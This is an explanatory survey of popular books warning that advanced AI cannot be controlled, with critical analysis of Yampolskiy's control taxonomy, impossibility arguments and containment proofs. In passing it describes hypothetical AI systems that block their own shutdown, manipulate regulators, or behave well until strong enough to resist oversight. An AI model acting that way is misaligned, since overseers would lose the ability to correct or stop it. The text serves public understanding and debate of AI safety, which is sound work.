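# Popular books of 2022–2026 arguing that advanced AI cannot be controlled

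## The books, their authors and the claim they share

Between 2023 and 2025, five authors published books for general readers warning that people may be unable to keep control of artificial intelligence (AI) once it outperforms them. The books are Darren McKee's *Uncontrollable* (2023), Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), Christopher DiCarlo's *Building a God* (2025), James Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and *Driven to Extinction* (2025), by the pseudonymous Axiom. All five claim that companies are racing to build AI more capable than people before anyone has shown how people would direct, correct or stop it. The authors' confidence in this claim varies widely.

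McKee states the claim most cautiously. In *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk* (2023), a post introducing his book to an online forum, he wrote that "we may not be able to fully align or control advanced AI systems". Both "may" and "fully" qualify the claim, and his conclusion is modest. He argues that since nobody knows how things will go, people should be prudent and start work on safety now.

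In a sample chapter from *Driven to Extinction*, Axiom writes that he thinks alignment (giving an AI system goals that agree with what people want) is impossible, not just hard. He thinks it cannot be achieved technically, cannot be enforced, and cannot be deployed at scale while companies and states compete.

Yampolskiy's public statements fall between these two. In a press statement quoted by Newsweek, he asked why so many researchers assume that the control problem is solvable, and answered that "there is no evidence for that, no proof". His publisher's press release, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, adds that nobody should develop AI without such a proof. Courthouse News then made the claim stronger in *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book*, writing that the world should stop developing AI because it is impossible to control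 safely. But a lack of proof that AI can be controlled does not show that control is impossible. Mathematicians, for example, have no proof that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and they do not conclude from this that the statement is false.

### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at most of them. Writers shift these boundaries, sometimes within one argument. A. Nobody's essay *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, the basis for the first chapter of *Driven to Extinction*, defines AGI as a machine capable of human-level reasoning across all domains. In the book, the same sentence refers to "superintelligent AGI", which reasons beyond the human level. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI by its economic output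 instead. The choice of definition matters because an argument that holds for a system smarter than everyone overseeing it may fail for one that only equals a competent employee.

Control is people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. A system is aligned if its goals agree with what its makers or users want. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site of the University of Texas, describes a broader aim, which is to make the actions of advanced AI fit the interests of humans in general. Control and alignment can exist without each other. Operators who can switch off a program at any time have control of it, even if it pursues the wrong goal. A system could also share its owners' goals exactly but be out of control because nobody could switch it off.

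### How engineers make a modern AI model

Engineers train modern language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, rather than writing out their rules. With tax software, by contrast, a programmer writes the rules and can look for the faulty line when the software makes a mistake. To train a language model, engineers set up a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, that start at random values. Then they feed it text. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next, and a training algorithm compares these probabilities with the word that did come next. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the right word. The penalty is about 1.61 when *p* is 0.2, but only 0.69 when *p* is 0.5. The algorithm calculates which small change to each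 parameter would lower the penalty, makes all the changes together and moves on to the next batch, through trillions of words.

Developers then train the model further. People rate its answers, or a program checks whether its code runs and its sums are correct, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to favour answers that score well. The developers choose the data, the scoring and the length of training, but they do not write the model's behaviour, and the resulting file of numbers contains no written goal. If the model does something they dislike, they can train it further, filter its outputs or restrict what it can access, but they can't correct it by deleting a rule from the file.

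This is a real difference from older software, and much of the case for uncontrollability starts from it. But it does not settle much on its own, because people can make good use of something they don't yet understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it acts.

### Earlier books, and what ChatGPT changed

General readers could find the argument well before 2022. Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) warned that a machine able to improve itself would tend to preserve itself and gather resources. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that people would have to solve the control problem before the first superintelligence arrived, since they might not get a second try. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) traced the danger to machines with fixed objectives and proposed building machines that stay unsure about what people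 want.

In 2013 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Barrat that existing AI had no such drives, though he granted that machines' goals might change as they got smarter. For most readers the matter was hypothetical. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, authors could point to a product their readers had used. Soon afterwards, the heads of AI companies said publicly that their own work might lead to human extinction. McKee gives those statements as the reason for his book's alarming cover.

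### The five books

The books in this group were published between 2022 and 2026, are written for readers outside the field, and are mainly about the possibility that people lose control of AI more capable than they are. The five differ in how much they focus on that possibility.

McKee is a host of the podcast *The Reality Check*, according to the *(Your) Area of Interest* episode *Darren McKee / Challenging Intelligence*. He published *Uncontrollable* in November 2023 because he knew of no up-to-date book wholly about AI safety for newcomers, including people with no science background. He had friends, relatives and some policymakers in mind, and he told forum members who already followed the debate that they would find little new in it. He argues that AI is improving quickly, that control of it may fail, and that uncertainty about this is a reason to act early. The title is stronger than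 that argument, and McKee himself called the inside of the book "more nuanced and cautious" than its title and cover.

Yampolskiy is the only one of the five known to be a computer scientist. He is a tenured associate professor at the University of Louisville in Kentucky, where he founded and directs the Cyber Security Lab, and he has been a research adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence. His 2024 book is the closest of the five to an academic work. Five of its thirteen chapters each cover something he thinks people cannot do with advanced AI: predict it, explain it, verify it, own it or control it. Later chapters cover accidents, consciousness and whether a machine could be a person. He argues that nobody has shown advanced AI to be controllable, so nobody should build it. Barrat recommended the book to both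 AI professionals and general readers. Another endorser, the philosopher Marcus Arvan, read it as showing that AI is "likely to become uncontrollable", which is a weaker claim than the title because it is about probability.

These endorsements also show that the authors belong to a small circle. Barrat praised Yampolskiy's book, Yampolskiy praised McKee's, and the physicist Max Tegmark praised both books. Agreement among the authors should therefore not count as several independent judgments.

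DiCarlo is an ethicist who works on AI. *Building a God*, published on 21 January 2025, is also for the general public. It covers healthcare, education, disinformation, deepfakes and the prospect of machines surpassing human intelligence, which the publisher describes as close to inevitable. DiCarlo argues that a technology this dangerous needs ethical rules and a global system of governance to enforce them. The publisher's description mentions options such as a United Nations charter and a regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Of the five books, this one fits the group most loosely, because DiCarlo's main proposal makes sense only if people can still control either the technology or the decision to build it.

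Barrat, an author and documentary filmmaker, returned to the subject of his 2013 book in *The Intelligence Explosion*, published on 16 September 2025. The title refers to a process in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, overtake human intelligence and escape human control. According to the American book-review magazine Kirkus Reviews (2025), Barrat argues that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have released generative models whose behaviour they cannot predict and are now racing towards AGI without understanding the risks. The reviewer describes the book as an introduction to AI's darker potential, with plentiful notes for further reading, and says Barrat's central concern is a "present inability" to align superintelligent systems with human values. That wording allows for a later solution, and Barrat offers some hope, though he expects a catastrophe if the race continues as it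 is.

*Driven to Extinction* came out in paperback on 26 August 2025. Axiom, who says only that he is neither a technology entrepreneur nor an academic, argues that competition between companies and between states will defeat safety whatever researchers discover. According to the publisher's description, the book fills a gap in the discussion of AI safety because most writers ask how to align a superintelligence, while Axiom asks who would use an aligned one if the safeguards made it slower than a rival's.

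### Two names for *Driven to Extinction*

*Driven to Extinction* (2025) appeared under two author names, which almost certainly belong to the same person. On 7 July 2025 a forum user called funnyfranco offered it as a free PDF, subtitled *Capitalism, Competition, and the Upcoming AGI Catastrophe* and signed "A. Nobody". He explained that the book had grown out of a series of essays, that he had no credentials, and that he might one day sell a "more polished edition". Seven weeks later a 230-page paperback followed under the name Axiom, with the subtitle *The Terminal Logic of Superintelligence* and an author's note that opens with the words "i am nobody".

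The texts also match. The sample chapter, which carries the paperback's subtitle, covers the same material as the essay by A. Nobody, often in the same words. Both describe an AGI that has a hundred years to solve climate change and prevents its own shutdown, a fleet of military drones that must never stop operating, and a hedge fund's trading system that manipulates its regulators. They also share a sentence about humanity creating a genie without the wisdom to make wishes. Neither the forum post nor the bookseller's listing connects the two names, so the identification is an inference, but a safe one.

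The author mostly softened the essay when revising it into a chapter. AGI's escape from control went from "inevitable" to "near-inevitable". In the essay, a benevolent AGI would have to destroy or enslave humanity. In the chapter, it would have to act against humanity, perhaps by eliminating only part of it. The essay also described people building AI in a basement, given enough computing power, but in the chapter the author concedes that AGI development is extremely resource-intensive for now. These changes seem inconsistent with the publisher's promise of a book with "no hedging language" and with the author's insistence in the chapter that alignment has no degrees.

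### Neighbouring titles

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, the two leaders of MIRI, is the best-known book of the period. It calls for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. It meets the same test as the five, but its fame sets it apart from them. Mark Huntington (2026), a physician who reviewed it for a family-medicine journal, explains that it is about the phase after current AI, when companies give AI the task of developing more advanced AI. The warning in the title is also conditional. It applies to a superintelligence that somebody builds with anything like current techniques, so it leaves open that other techniques might work. In the sample chapter of *Driven to Extinction*, written before the other book came out, Axiom objects to this. He expects an unspoken "unless" at the end of Yudkowsky and Soares's title, and he thinks any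 such exception lets developers reply that they are already safe enough.

Other recent books cover related ground without arguing that control must fail. Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete* (2026) argues for ending the attempt to replace human labour with machines, and Lovely holds that solving the alignment problem would be neither necessary nor sufficient to deal with the harm. *Minds We Create* (2026), an introduction for general readers by the head of a consulting firm in Strasbourg, takes the risk seriously but does not commit to an outcome. It reports estimates of the probability of civilisation-scale catastrophe, from below 1 per cent among economists to between 10 and 50 per cent among safety researchers at leading AI companies. Yampolskiy also co-wrote a later book, *Considerations on the AI Endgame* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2025), with Soenke Ziesche, an AI consultant who works mostly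 for the United Nations. It surveys ethical and social questions, beginning with the welfare of AI systems, for researchers, policymakers and interested outsiders.

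## What control means, and whose values a controlled AI would serve

Whether people can control advanced AI depends partly on what counts as control. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, gathered more than thirty definitions of the control problem and condensed them into the question of how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He argues that no design can guarantee that people will be both safe and in control. He published a journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and covered the subject in the sixth chapter of his 2024 book. The passages his publisher quoted from the book in *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled* match the paper almost word for word.

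### A passenger asks the car to stop

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, and illustrates them with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | What the passenger still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway | Whether and when the car stops |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder | That the car stops soon |
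| Aligned | Infers that she probably needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop | The purpose of the stop, if the car has guessed it correctly |
| Delegated | Waits for no order, and drives her to the gym because a workout would do her good | Nothing |

In 2020 he placed voice assistants such as Siri under explicit control, because they took commands almost literally. Implicit control adds some common sense. Aligned control adds a model of the person, which the machine uses to work out why she gave the order. Programmers wanted something like this long before language models existed. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes an old computer, the Symbolics Lisp Machine, that had a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". A programmer who got an error could type it, and surprisingly often the machine would work out what she had meant to do.

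Guessing at intentions also introduces a new kind of error. If the passenger said "stop" because she saw an injured cyclist by the road, a car that infers she needs a toilet break will drive her miles from where she wants to be.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use Yampolskiy's scheme to define loss of control, but they call aligned control "intention-based control" to avoid confusion with alignment in the wider sense. They say control is lost when implicit or intention-based control fails, so that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They exclude explicit control because literal obedience is unsafe, and delegated control because the system no longer follows human commands at all.

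Yampolskiy also considers a fifth arrangement, in which a person and an AI merge into a cyborg. He expects the human brain to become the slower part and eventually to have no role in the cyborg's decisions.

### Why he thinks people cannot be both safe and in control

Yampolskiy first argues that obedience is dangerous. People give orders that are ambiguous, mistaken or malicious, and a machine that follows them to the letter will sometimes do harm. For example, a self-driving car might halt in fast traffic because its passenger told it to stop. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey he wrote with Mario Brcic, argues more generally that control is not enough for safety, because people often make unsafe choices themselves. It also matters who gives the orders. Yampolskiy says that if any user can command a system, you are not controlling it. But a system that can refuse malicious users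 may sometimes refuse everyone else too.

This much is hard to dispute. He then argues that each step towards safety takes a decision away from the person. The car that waits for a safe place to stop decides the timing for her, and the car that heads for a rest stop acts on a guess about the purpose of her order instead of following it. Uuk and colleagues accept this trade-off. They add that nobody can fully control a system with some autonomy, because people can't reliably control actions they can't predict.

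But giving up a decision can increase a person's control over the result. When a wheel is about to lock, anti-lock brakes release and reapply many times a second, however hard the driver is pressing the pedal. The driver no longer decides the brake pressure but can steer while braking hard. Most drivers would say they have more control with these brakes, and they do under the definition in *Impossibility Results in AI*, which says that one system controls another if it can influence the other so as to reach the states it wants. A passenger who wants to be standing safely at the roadside is more likely to get there in the car that picks its own stopping place. So Yampolskiy is right that safer machines take over choices about individual actions, but it doesn't follow that people lose control over outcomes at the same rate.

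Yampolskiy thinks people lose both control and safety at the far end of his scale, where the machine decides everything. His example is a proposal by Yudkowsky that an AI should carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown into the people we would like to be. The AI would serve those improved humans, so they would control it instead of us, and we might reject what they want. They might even come to believe something fatal to humanity, such as that having children is wrong.

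The weak step in this argument is Yampolskiy's claim that a superintelligent adviser must have values different from ours, because with the same values it "would not be very useful". An adviser can be useful through knowledge alone. A patient and her doctor may both want her to recover, and she consults him because he knows more medicine. To show that delegation is unsafe, Yampolskiy needs a separate reason to expect a superintelligence to have different values. He offers one in an email to Courthouse News, where he wrote that by default most non-human agents would not share human values. That may be true, but it is a claim about how hard alignment is, and it does not follow from the definition of delegated control.

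He says implicit and aligned control, which fall between the extremes, trade safety against control without guaranteeing either. He claims to prove that no kind of control provides both "with 100% certainty". No bridge or vaccine comes with that guarantee, but he applies the standard to AI because he thinks there is "no such thing as partial safety" when human survival is at stake. Yet he also describes an equilibrium in which developers give up some capability in return for some control, and writes that such a system could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a shorter version of the paper in Daily Philosophy, he calls this equilibrium "our best chance to protect our species". If a limited risk is acceptable there, then partial safety is worth something, and we should ask how much safety and control people can have together. He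 leaves out that question when he says humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both".

### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy models his second argument against explicit control on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on the self-referring sentence Kurt Gödel used to show that arithmetic contains truths its own rules cannot prove. Suppose someone gives an explicitly controlled AI the order "Disobey!" The AI can obey only by disobeying, which violates the order, and if it disobeys, it also violates the order. Yampolskiy concludes that the AI is uncontrolled in either case.

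Yampolskiy is right that no behaviour could count as carrying out an order to disobey, since obeying it would mean not obeying it. But that is just as true when the order is given to a soldier, a dog or a pocket calculator, so it has nothing to do with intelligence. He distinguishes this order from one that nobody can fulfil, such as "draw a four-sided triangle", because here the attempt to obey produces the disobedience. The difference is real but has little practical importance, because in both cases the fault is in the order.

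A programmer would handle the order "Disobey!" like division by zero, by having the machine report an error and carry on as before. Nobody thinks a calculator is out of control because it shows an error when someone enters 5 ÷ 0. A person who shouts "Disobey!" at a car also hasn't said what she wants to happen, so she loses nothing when the car doesn't do it. If she means "disobey all my later orders", the paradox disappears, since the car can comply by ignoring her from then on. She has then given up control by choice, which is a good reason for designers to exempt the stop command from any such order.

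The paradox shows that no machine can follow every string of words phrased as an order. For this to matter, Yampolskiy would have to show that the failure spreads to ordinary orders like "stop" or "slow down", and he doesn't. Gödel's result did not spread in that way either, and mathematicians went on proving theorems after 1931, as Yampolskiy notes when he urges safety researchers not to give up. His case against literal obedience doesn't need the paradox, because the example of the car stopped in the middle of the motorway is reason enough. His argument from theorems about what computers can decide is separate and more serious.

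### Pilots, surgeons and partial control

People already depend on agents who know more than they do. Airline passengers choose a destination and leave the flying to the pilots. A patient consents to an operation, but the surgeon decides where to cut. Shareholders can't follow most of what a company's managers do. In each case the person in charge hands over many decisions and keeps a few important ones, including the decision to end the arrangement. An airline can dismiss a pilot, and a patient can refuse a second operation. It seems reasonable to call this control, even though nobody dictates each thing the pilot or surgeon does.

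The main objection to Yampolskiy's argument is that control comes in degrees, and delegation that people can take back is one of them. Complete control, as he describes it, is a demanding standard. It would include being able to set a system's intelligence to a chosen range, such as an IQ of 70 to 80, to remove its ability to drive or remember faces, and to give it any moral code. No employer has that much control over an employee, and people manage without it because they seldom need it.

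Other writers' definitions of control allow for degrees. Uuk and colleagues report a classification by Stix and colleagues that runs from "deviation", where the harm is small and easy to interrupt, through a "bounded" loss of control to a "strict" one, where the harm is severe and hard to stop. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI safety requires effective controllability, judges control by whether a system remains subject to explicit authority when its usual behaviour is unsafe or in dispute. By that test, a car could interpret most requests freely and still be under control, as long as it obeyed when the passenger said "No, stop here." Designers can combine two of Yampolskiy's four kinds of control in one machine, using aligned control for ordinary requests and explicit control for a few commands.

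The combination has drawbacks. *Position* lists excessive refusals, unnecessary human intervention and disputes over who may override the system. Stopping is also not always safe, as in the motorway example, and an aeroplane in flight has no safe equivalent of a stop button. But these are design problems, and engineers in other industries have dealt with similar ones.

Yampolskiy replies that all of this fails once the agent is far more capable than the people in charge of it. "Less intelligent agents (people) can't permanently control more intelligent agents", he writes in a passage of the book quoted by Courthouse News. An airline can dismiss a pilot because it can find out that he flew badly and he can't prevent his dismissal. A superintelligence might behave well until it was strong enough to resist, a possibility Bostrom named the "treacherous turn". Yampolskiy also argues that whatever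 controls a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent. People would therefore need a second controlled superintelligence to control the first, a third to control the second, and so on without end.

The regress assumes that a controller must match what it controls, but this isn't always true. Auditors catch traders who are cleverer than they are, because the traders have to leave records. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. A computer may need years to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but it can check them almost instantly by multiplying them. Checking helps less when the answer is a plan for running an economy, because the checker may not know what a good result looks like until it is too late.

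Still, his reply has some force, because the pilot example depends on pilots having normal human abilities, wanting to get home alive, and being subject to courts that can send them to prison. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy quotes, describes the control problem as a version of the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone you employ to act in your interest. Gans says it arises when three conditions all hold: the AI's interests differ from its user's, it wants more resources than are held by agents no stronger than the user, and it has more power than the user. Greater intelligence is not one of these conditions. A surgeon may know far more than the hospital's managers, but the managers control the operating theatre and her salary. Yampolskiy's reply works only if greater intelligence brings greater power and users cannot prevent that by limiting what the system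 can reach.

Yampolskiy himself raises the example of babies, who get their more capable parents to feed them, comfort them and get up at night. He accepts that parents' values may be aligned with their babies' interests and that babies are much better off with parents than without them, but he denies that babies are in control. He says humanity must choose between being cared for in this way and remaining free.

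The comparison leaves out that babies do not design their parents. Tobias Baumann, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, is optimistic because of this kind of difference. He argues that designers can set an artificial agent's structure and goals "at will" and need only one method that works. He put the chance of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at about 90 per cent, or 80 per cent after accounting for people who disagreed with him. These figures are personal estimates, and developers who train a model have less of this freedom than he supposes. Yampolskiy complains that optimists offer opinions in place of proof. His own reply is open to a similar complaint, because it relies partly on the claim that there seems to be no evidence that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely.

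The strength of the reply also depends on which systems it covers. Yampolskiy deliberately analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for later work. He grants that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable. An AI that matches a competent employee lies between the two, and the comparison with pilots and surgeons fits it much better than it fits a superintelligence.

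But people can also lose the ability to take a decision back even if no superintelligence resists them. Uuk and colleagues describe what the *International AI Safety Report* calls passive loss of control, in which competition and trust lead people to hand over important decisions, and these then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. People can take back a delegated job only while someone can still do it. A delivery firm that dismissed its last human dispatcher five years ago, for example, probably won't switch off its routing software on a busy morning, even if it has the legal right to.

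### DiCarlo on disobedience and human values

Even a controlled AI would have to act on somebody's idea of what is good. In *Building a God*, DiCarlo doubts that anyone can settle whose idea that should be, or that the AI would accept the answer.

He warns that an AGI might gain consciousness and disobey what he calls "its humanly programmed ethical behavior commands". On the podcast Keen On, he warned that superintelligent systems might one day develop ethical frameworks of their own. He raised this concern as early as 2016, in an IEEE Technology and Society Magazine article that discussed "emergent consciousness" in machines and the possibility of what he called the Frankenstein Effect.

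The trade magazine Publishers Weekly objected in its review of DiCarlo's book that he has all this happen "by means unspecified". The objection is fair, and consciousness would not explain how it happens. Conscious soldiers mostly obey orders, and a printer can fail to carry out a command without being conscious. DiCarlo could have made a better case by describing a failure of training, which requires neither consciousness nor rebellion. Developers train current models rather than programming ethics into them, so a model may learn something that only resembles what they wanted. The difference could stay hidden until the model encounters a situation unlike its training.

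A machine might also disobey because its ethics worked as intended. Yampolskiy points out that a person who gives a value-aligned AI a direct order may "get a 'no'" while the system tries to do what she really wants. An observer could find it difficult to tell this refusal from the kind DiCarlo fears. A company that wants its AI to refuse to help a poisoner has to accept some disobedience and decide which orders the AI should refuse.

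That brings in DiCarlo's other question. He asks who decides which human values count, and what it would mean for a machine to act on them. A definition that Yampolskiy takes from a writer named Worley makes the difficulty exact. Let *U*_H(x) be the value that a human H places on an outcome x, and *U*_A(x) the value that an AI places on it. The AI is aligned with H if, for every pair of outcomes x and y,

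*U*_H(x) ≤ *U*_H(y) implies *U*_A(x) ≤ *U*_A(y).

An AI aligned with a person in this sense must never rank two outcomes in the opposite order to that person. If Ann prefers y to x and Ben prefers x to y, the AI can meet this condition for both of them only by valuing x and y equally. An AI aligned with everyone would therefore be indifferent wherever any two people disagreed, which includes most questions people would want its help with.

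Voting does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a town can afford one new building. Ann ranks a clinic first, then a park, then a school. Ben ranks the park first, then the school, then the clinic. Cal ranks the school first, then the clinic, then the park. Two of the three prefer the clinic to the park, two prefer the park to the school, and two prefer the school to the clinic. Whatever the town builds, a majority would rather have something else. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

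Towns still build things when their residents disagree. People accept imperfect procedures partly because they can vote again later, and a permanent decision by a superintelligence would take that away. Developers could also solve a narrower technical problem without settling the moral question of whose values an AI should serve. Uuk and colleagues define alignment relative to a party, so a system is "developer-aligned" if it reliably pursues what its developers intend. A company might achieve this and fully control its AI while everyone outside the company had good reason to fear it.

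Publishers Weekly's reviewer thought DiCarlo's criticism of programming human values into AI was sound, but complained that he offered no better alternative. A criticism can be right without offering an alternative, but the complaint is stronger against a book that aims to guide policy. DiCarlo proposes governance, but the people who draft a charter for AI will have to decide whose values go into it, a question he says nobody can answer.

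In *Christopher DiCarlo on AI Ethics and the Hope We Get It Right*, Joel describes DiCarlo's proposal as a kind of "Geneva Conventions" for AI, which suggests a way around this problem. Governments with very different moral outlooks were able to sign the real Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners, civilians and the wounded, because the treaties forbid particular acts and do not require a shared view of the good life. A short list of things that no AI may do would need much less agreement than a complete set of human values, but it would still leave open what the AI should do within those limits.

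### A separate world for each person

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposed a way to align AI with humanity without requiring people to agree on values. He divides alignment into three tasks: learning what each person values, combining those values in a way everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He considers the second task the hardest, and probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, so he suggests skipping it. Instead, a superintelligent AI would give each person an "individual simulated universe", a virtual world indistinguishable from the real one, and would keep adjusting it to what that person wants. The idea became chapter 11 of his book, and a journal published a version of the paper under the title *Metaverse*.

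Yampolskiy describes two ways of living in such a world. Software could reproduce a person's mind inside the simulation, which would make it easy to back her up or restore her to an earlier state. Or robots could keep her body alive while her senses received the simulation, which would leave less doubt that she was still the same person. She might be a king or a slave there, and the world could be as dangerous as she liked, with an "undo button" for anything she regretted. The other inhabitants could be characters with no experiences. Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be best if she forgot the world was simulated. Two people could share a world if they agreed on its values, though it would suit each of them less well, and he recommends giving them the option of a "divorce".

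If this worked, it would remove the problem of combining values. Ann's AI would only have to match her ranking, so she could have her clinic and Ben could have his park without a vote.

Yampolskiy's scheme works best for people whose wishes concern only their own experience. He claims it is "strictly superior" for everyone except those who want other people's worlds to be worse. That exception is too narrow. A woman who wants her sick brother to recover wishes nobody harm, but a healthy simulated brother does not give her what she wants, even if she can't tell the difference. The same goes for someone who wants to end hunger in the actual world. Yampolskiy mentions the difference between a real and a "fake" world, but treats it as a question about people's psychology and well-being, to be studied later.

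Yampolskiy does not solve the other two tasks. He assumes that some method will learn people's values, and he sets aside how a computer would represent them. An example in the paper shows how much he is assuming. Volunteers in the Open-Source Wish Project tried to word common wishes so precisely that nothing could go wrong in granting them. Their wish for immortality specifies how fast the body should heal and how many days of illness are tolerable, and it defines "year" and "day" by an international standard. Yampolskiy judges the result "still far from foolproof".

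People would still come into conflict outside the simulations, because every world would run on the same stock of computers and energy. If Ann and Ben each wanted a vast universe, there would have to be some way to decide how much each of them got. Yampolskiy lists this among the weaknesses of his proposal, along with hostile users who might try to sabotage other people's worlds or the real one. He also counts it as a benefit that if one of these AIs failed, the damage would stay within its simulated universe, though the person living there would still be harmed.

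Another superintelligence would have to run the real world as a kind of "operating system", allocating resources and protecting the machines. Users could order whatever they liked inside their own worlds, but under Yampolskiy's classification they would have handed control of the real world to an AI. If it served them well, they would be like the babies in his comparison, whose parents are devoted to them but make all the decisions.

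## The claim that control is provably impossible

Besides definitions and paradoxes, Yampolskiy relies on theorems about what computers can decide. If these theorems applied to AI as he suggests, no amount of research would make a superintelligence safe. His 2020 paper quotes Yudkowsky, who had seen the word "impossible" used to mean either a mathematical proof from stated axioms or "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims for a proof. The main theorems he cites are sound, and a reader who knows only school mathematics can understand them well enough to judge where they apply.

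### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that prints "hello" once finishes, while one that keeps printing it never does. For some programs, nobody knows which will happen. One example goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, tests whether each is the sum of two primes, and stops at the first that isn't. It finishes only if Goldbach's conjecture, which says there is no such number, is false. Anyone with a general method for telling which programs finish could settle the conjecture without doing any number theory.

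Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such method. Suppose there were, and call it Halts. Given the text of any program P and any input x, Halts always finishes, and it correctly answers whether P would finish on x. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which does the following:

1. It takes the text of a program P.
2. It uses Halts to find out whether P would finish if P's input were P's own text.
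3. If the answer is yes, it loops for ever. If the answer is no, it stops.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if Halts outputs that it will finish, and stops if Halts outputs that it won't. Halts is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is right about every program, so Halts cannot exist.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question decidable if some algorithm always finishes and answers every case correctly, and undecidable if no algorithm does. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish, is undecidable because a solution would have to be right about every possible program. People can still tell that some programs finish, such as one that only prints "hello".

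Writers often overlook that the outcomes of some programs can be predicted without running them. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), for example, compares the halting problem to Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" and concludes that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". But another program could predict the outcome of a one-line program that prints "hello" by reading that line.

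### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that the difficulty extends far beyond halting. A program's behaviour is the outputs it gives for its inputs. If some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property. For example, no algorithm can determine for every password checker whether it accepts exactly one password.

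The theorem covers what programs do, not how they are written. For example, anyone can still check whether a program is longer than a hundred lines.

Mathematicians call a property non-trivial if some programs have it and some don't. Yampolskiy writes that the safety of AI is "the most non-trivial property possible", as if the theorem applied more strongly to more important properties. But the term has no degrees, so a program's safety is no more non-trivial than whether it prints the letter Q.

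### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to dangerous AI. They imagine a perfect harm-checker, Harm, which takes any program and its input and correctly answers whether running the program would harm people. They prove that Harm cannot exist, because it would solve the halting problem:

1. Choose any program M and an input x. The aim is to find out whether M finishes on x.
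2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs M on x in isolation, so that M cannot affect anyone. When M finishes, HaltHarm does something harmful, such as opening the floodgates of a dam above a town.
3. If M finishes, HaltHarm opens the floodgates. If M runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches that instruction and nobody is hurt.
4. Run Harm on HaltHarm. If the answer is "harmful", M finishes. If the answer is "harmless", M runs for ever.

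These steps work for every M and x, so anyone who had Harm could use it to solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is valid, but it has little to do with harm. If HaltHarm printed the letter Q instead of opening the floodgates, the same steps would show that no program can identify every program that prints Q.

Alfonseca and colleagues also require that the checker never raise a false alarm. They call a superintelligent machine containable only if a control strategy stops it from acting when it would do harm and "allows it otherwise". A more cautious checker is easy to write. It could block every program that contains an instruction to open the floodgates or has access to the dam's controls. This would block every version of HaltHarm, including those that would have run for ever and hurt nobody. Programmers already accept this kind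 of caution. Compilers for many programming languages reject some programs that would have worked, because the compiler cannot rule out a certain kind of error.

So the theorem allows a checker that never lets a harmful program through, provided that it sometimes blocks a harmless one. Blocking harmless programs makes the checker less useful, perhaps much less, since a checker that blocks every program is safe but useless.

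### From all programs to a superintelligence

To get from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues need to assume further that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input. Predicting what the machine will do would then require predicting what every possible program will do, which is impossible.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) disputes this assumption. It comes from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, whose researchers take the dangers of AI seriously. They point out that developers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program step by step, but that does not make her unpredictable in principle, because she has reasons for the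 calculations she chooses to do.

A machine can run arbitrary programs without giving them any power over the world. A web browser runs whatever code a web page contains, including code that nobody has analysed, and it can't determine which of these programs will finish. It still protects the files on your computer by giving the programs no access to them. Attackers sometimes find security holes in browsers, but these are mistakes in particular software that programmers can repair, and they do not follow from Turing's theorem.

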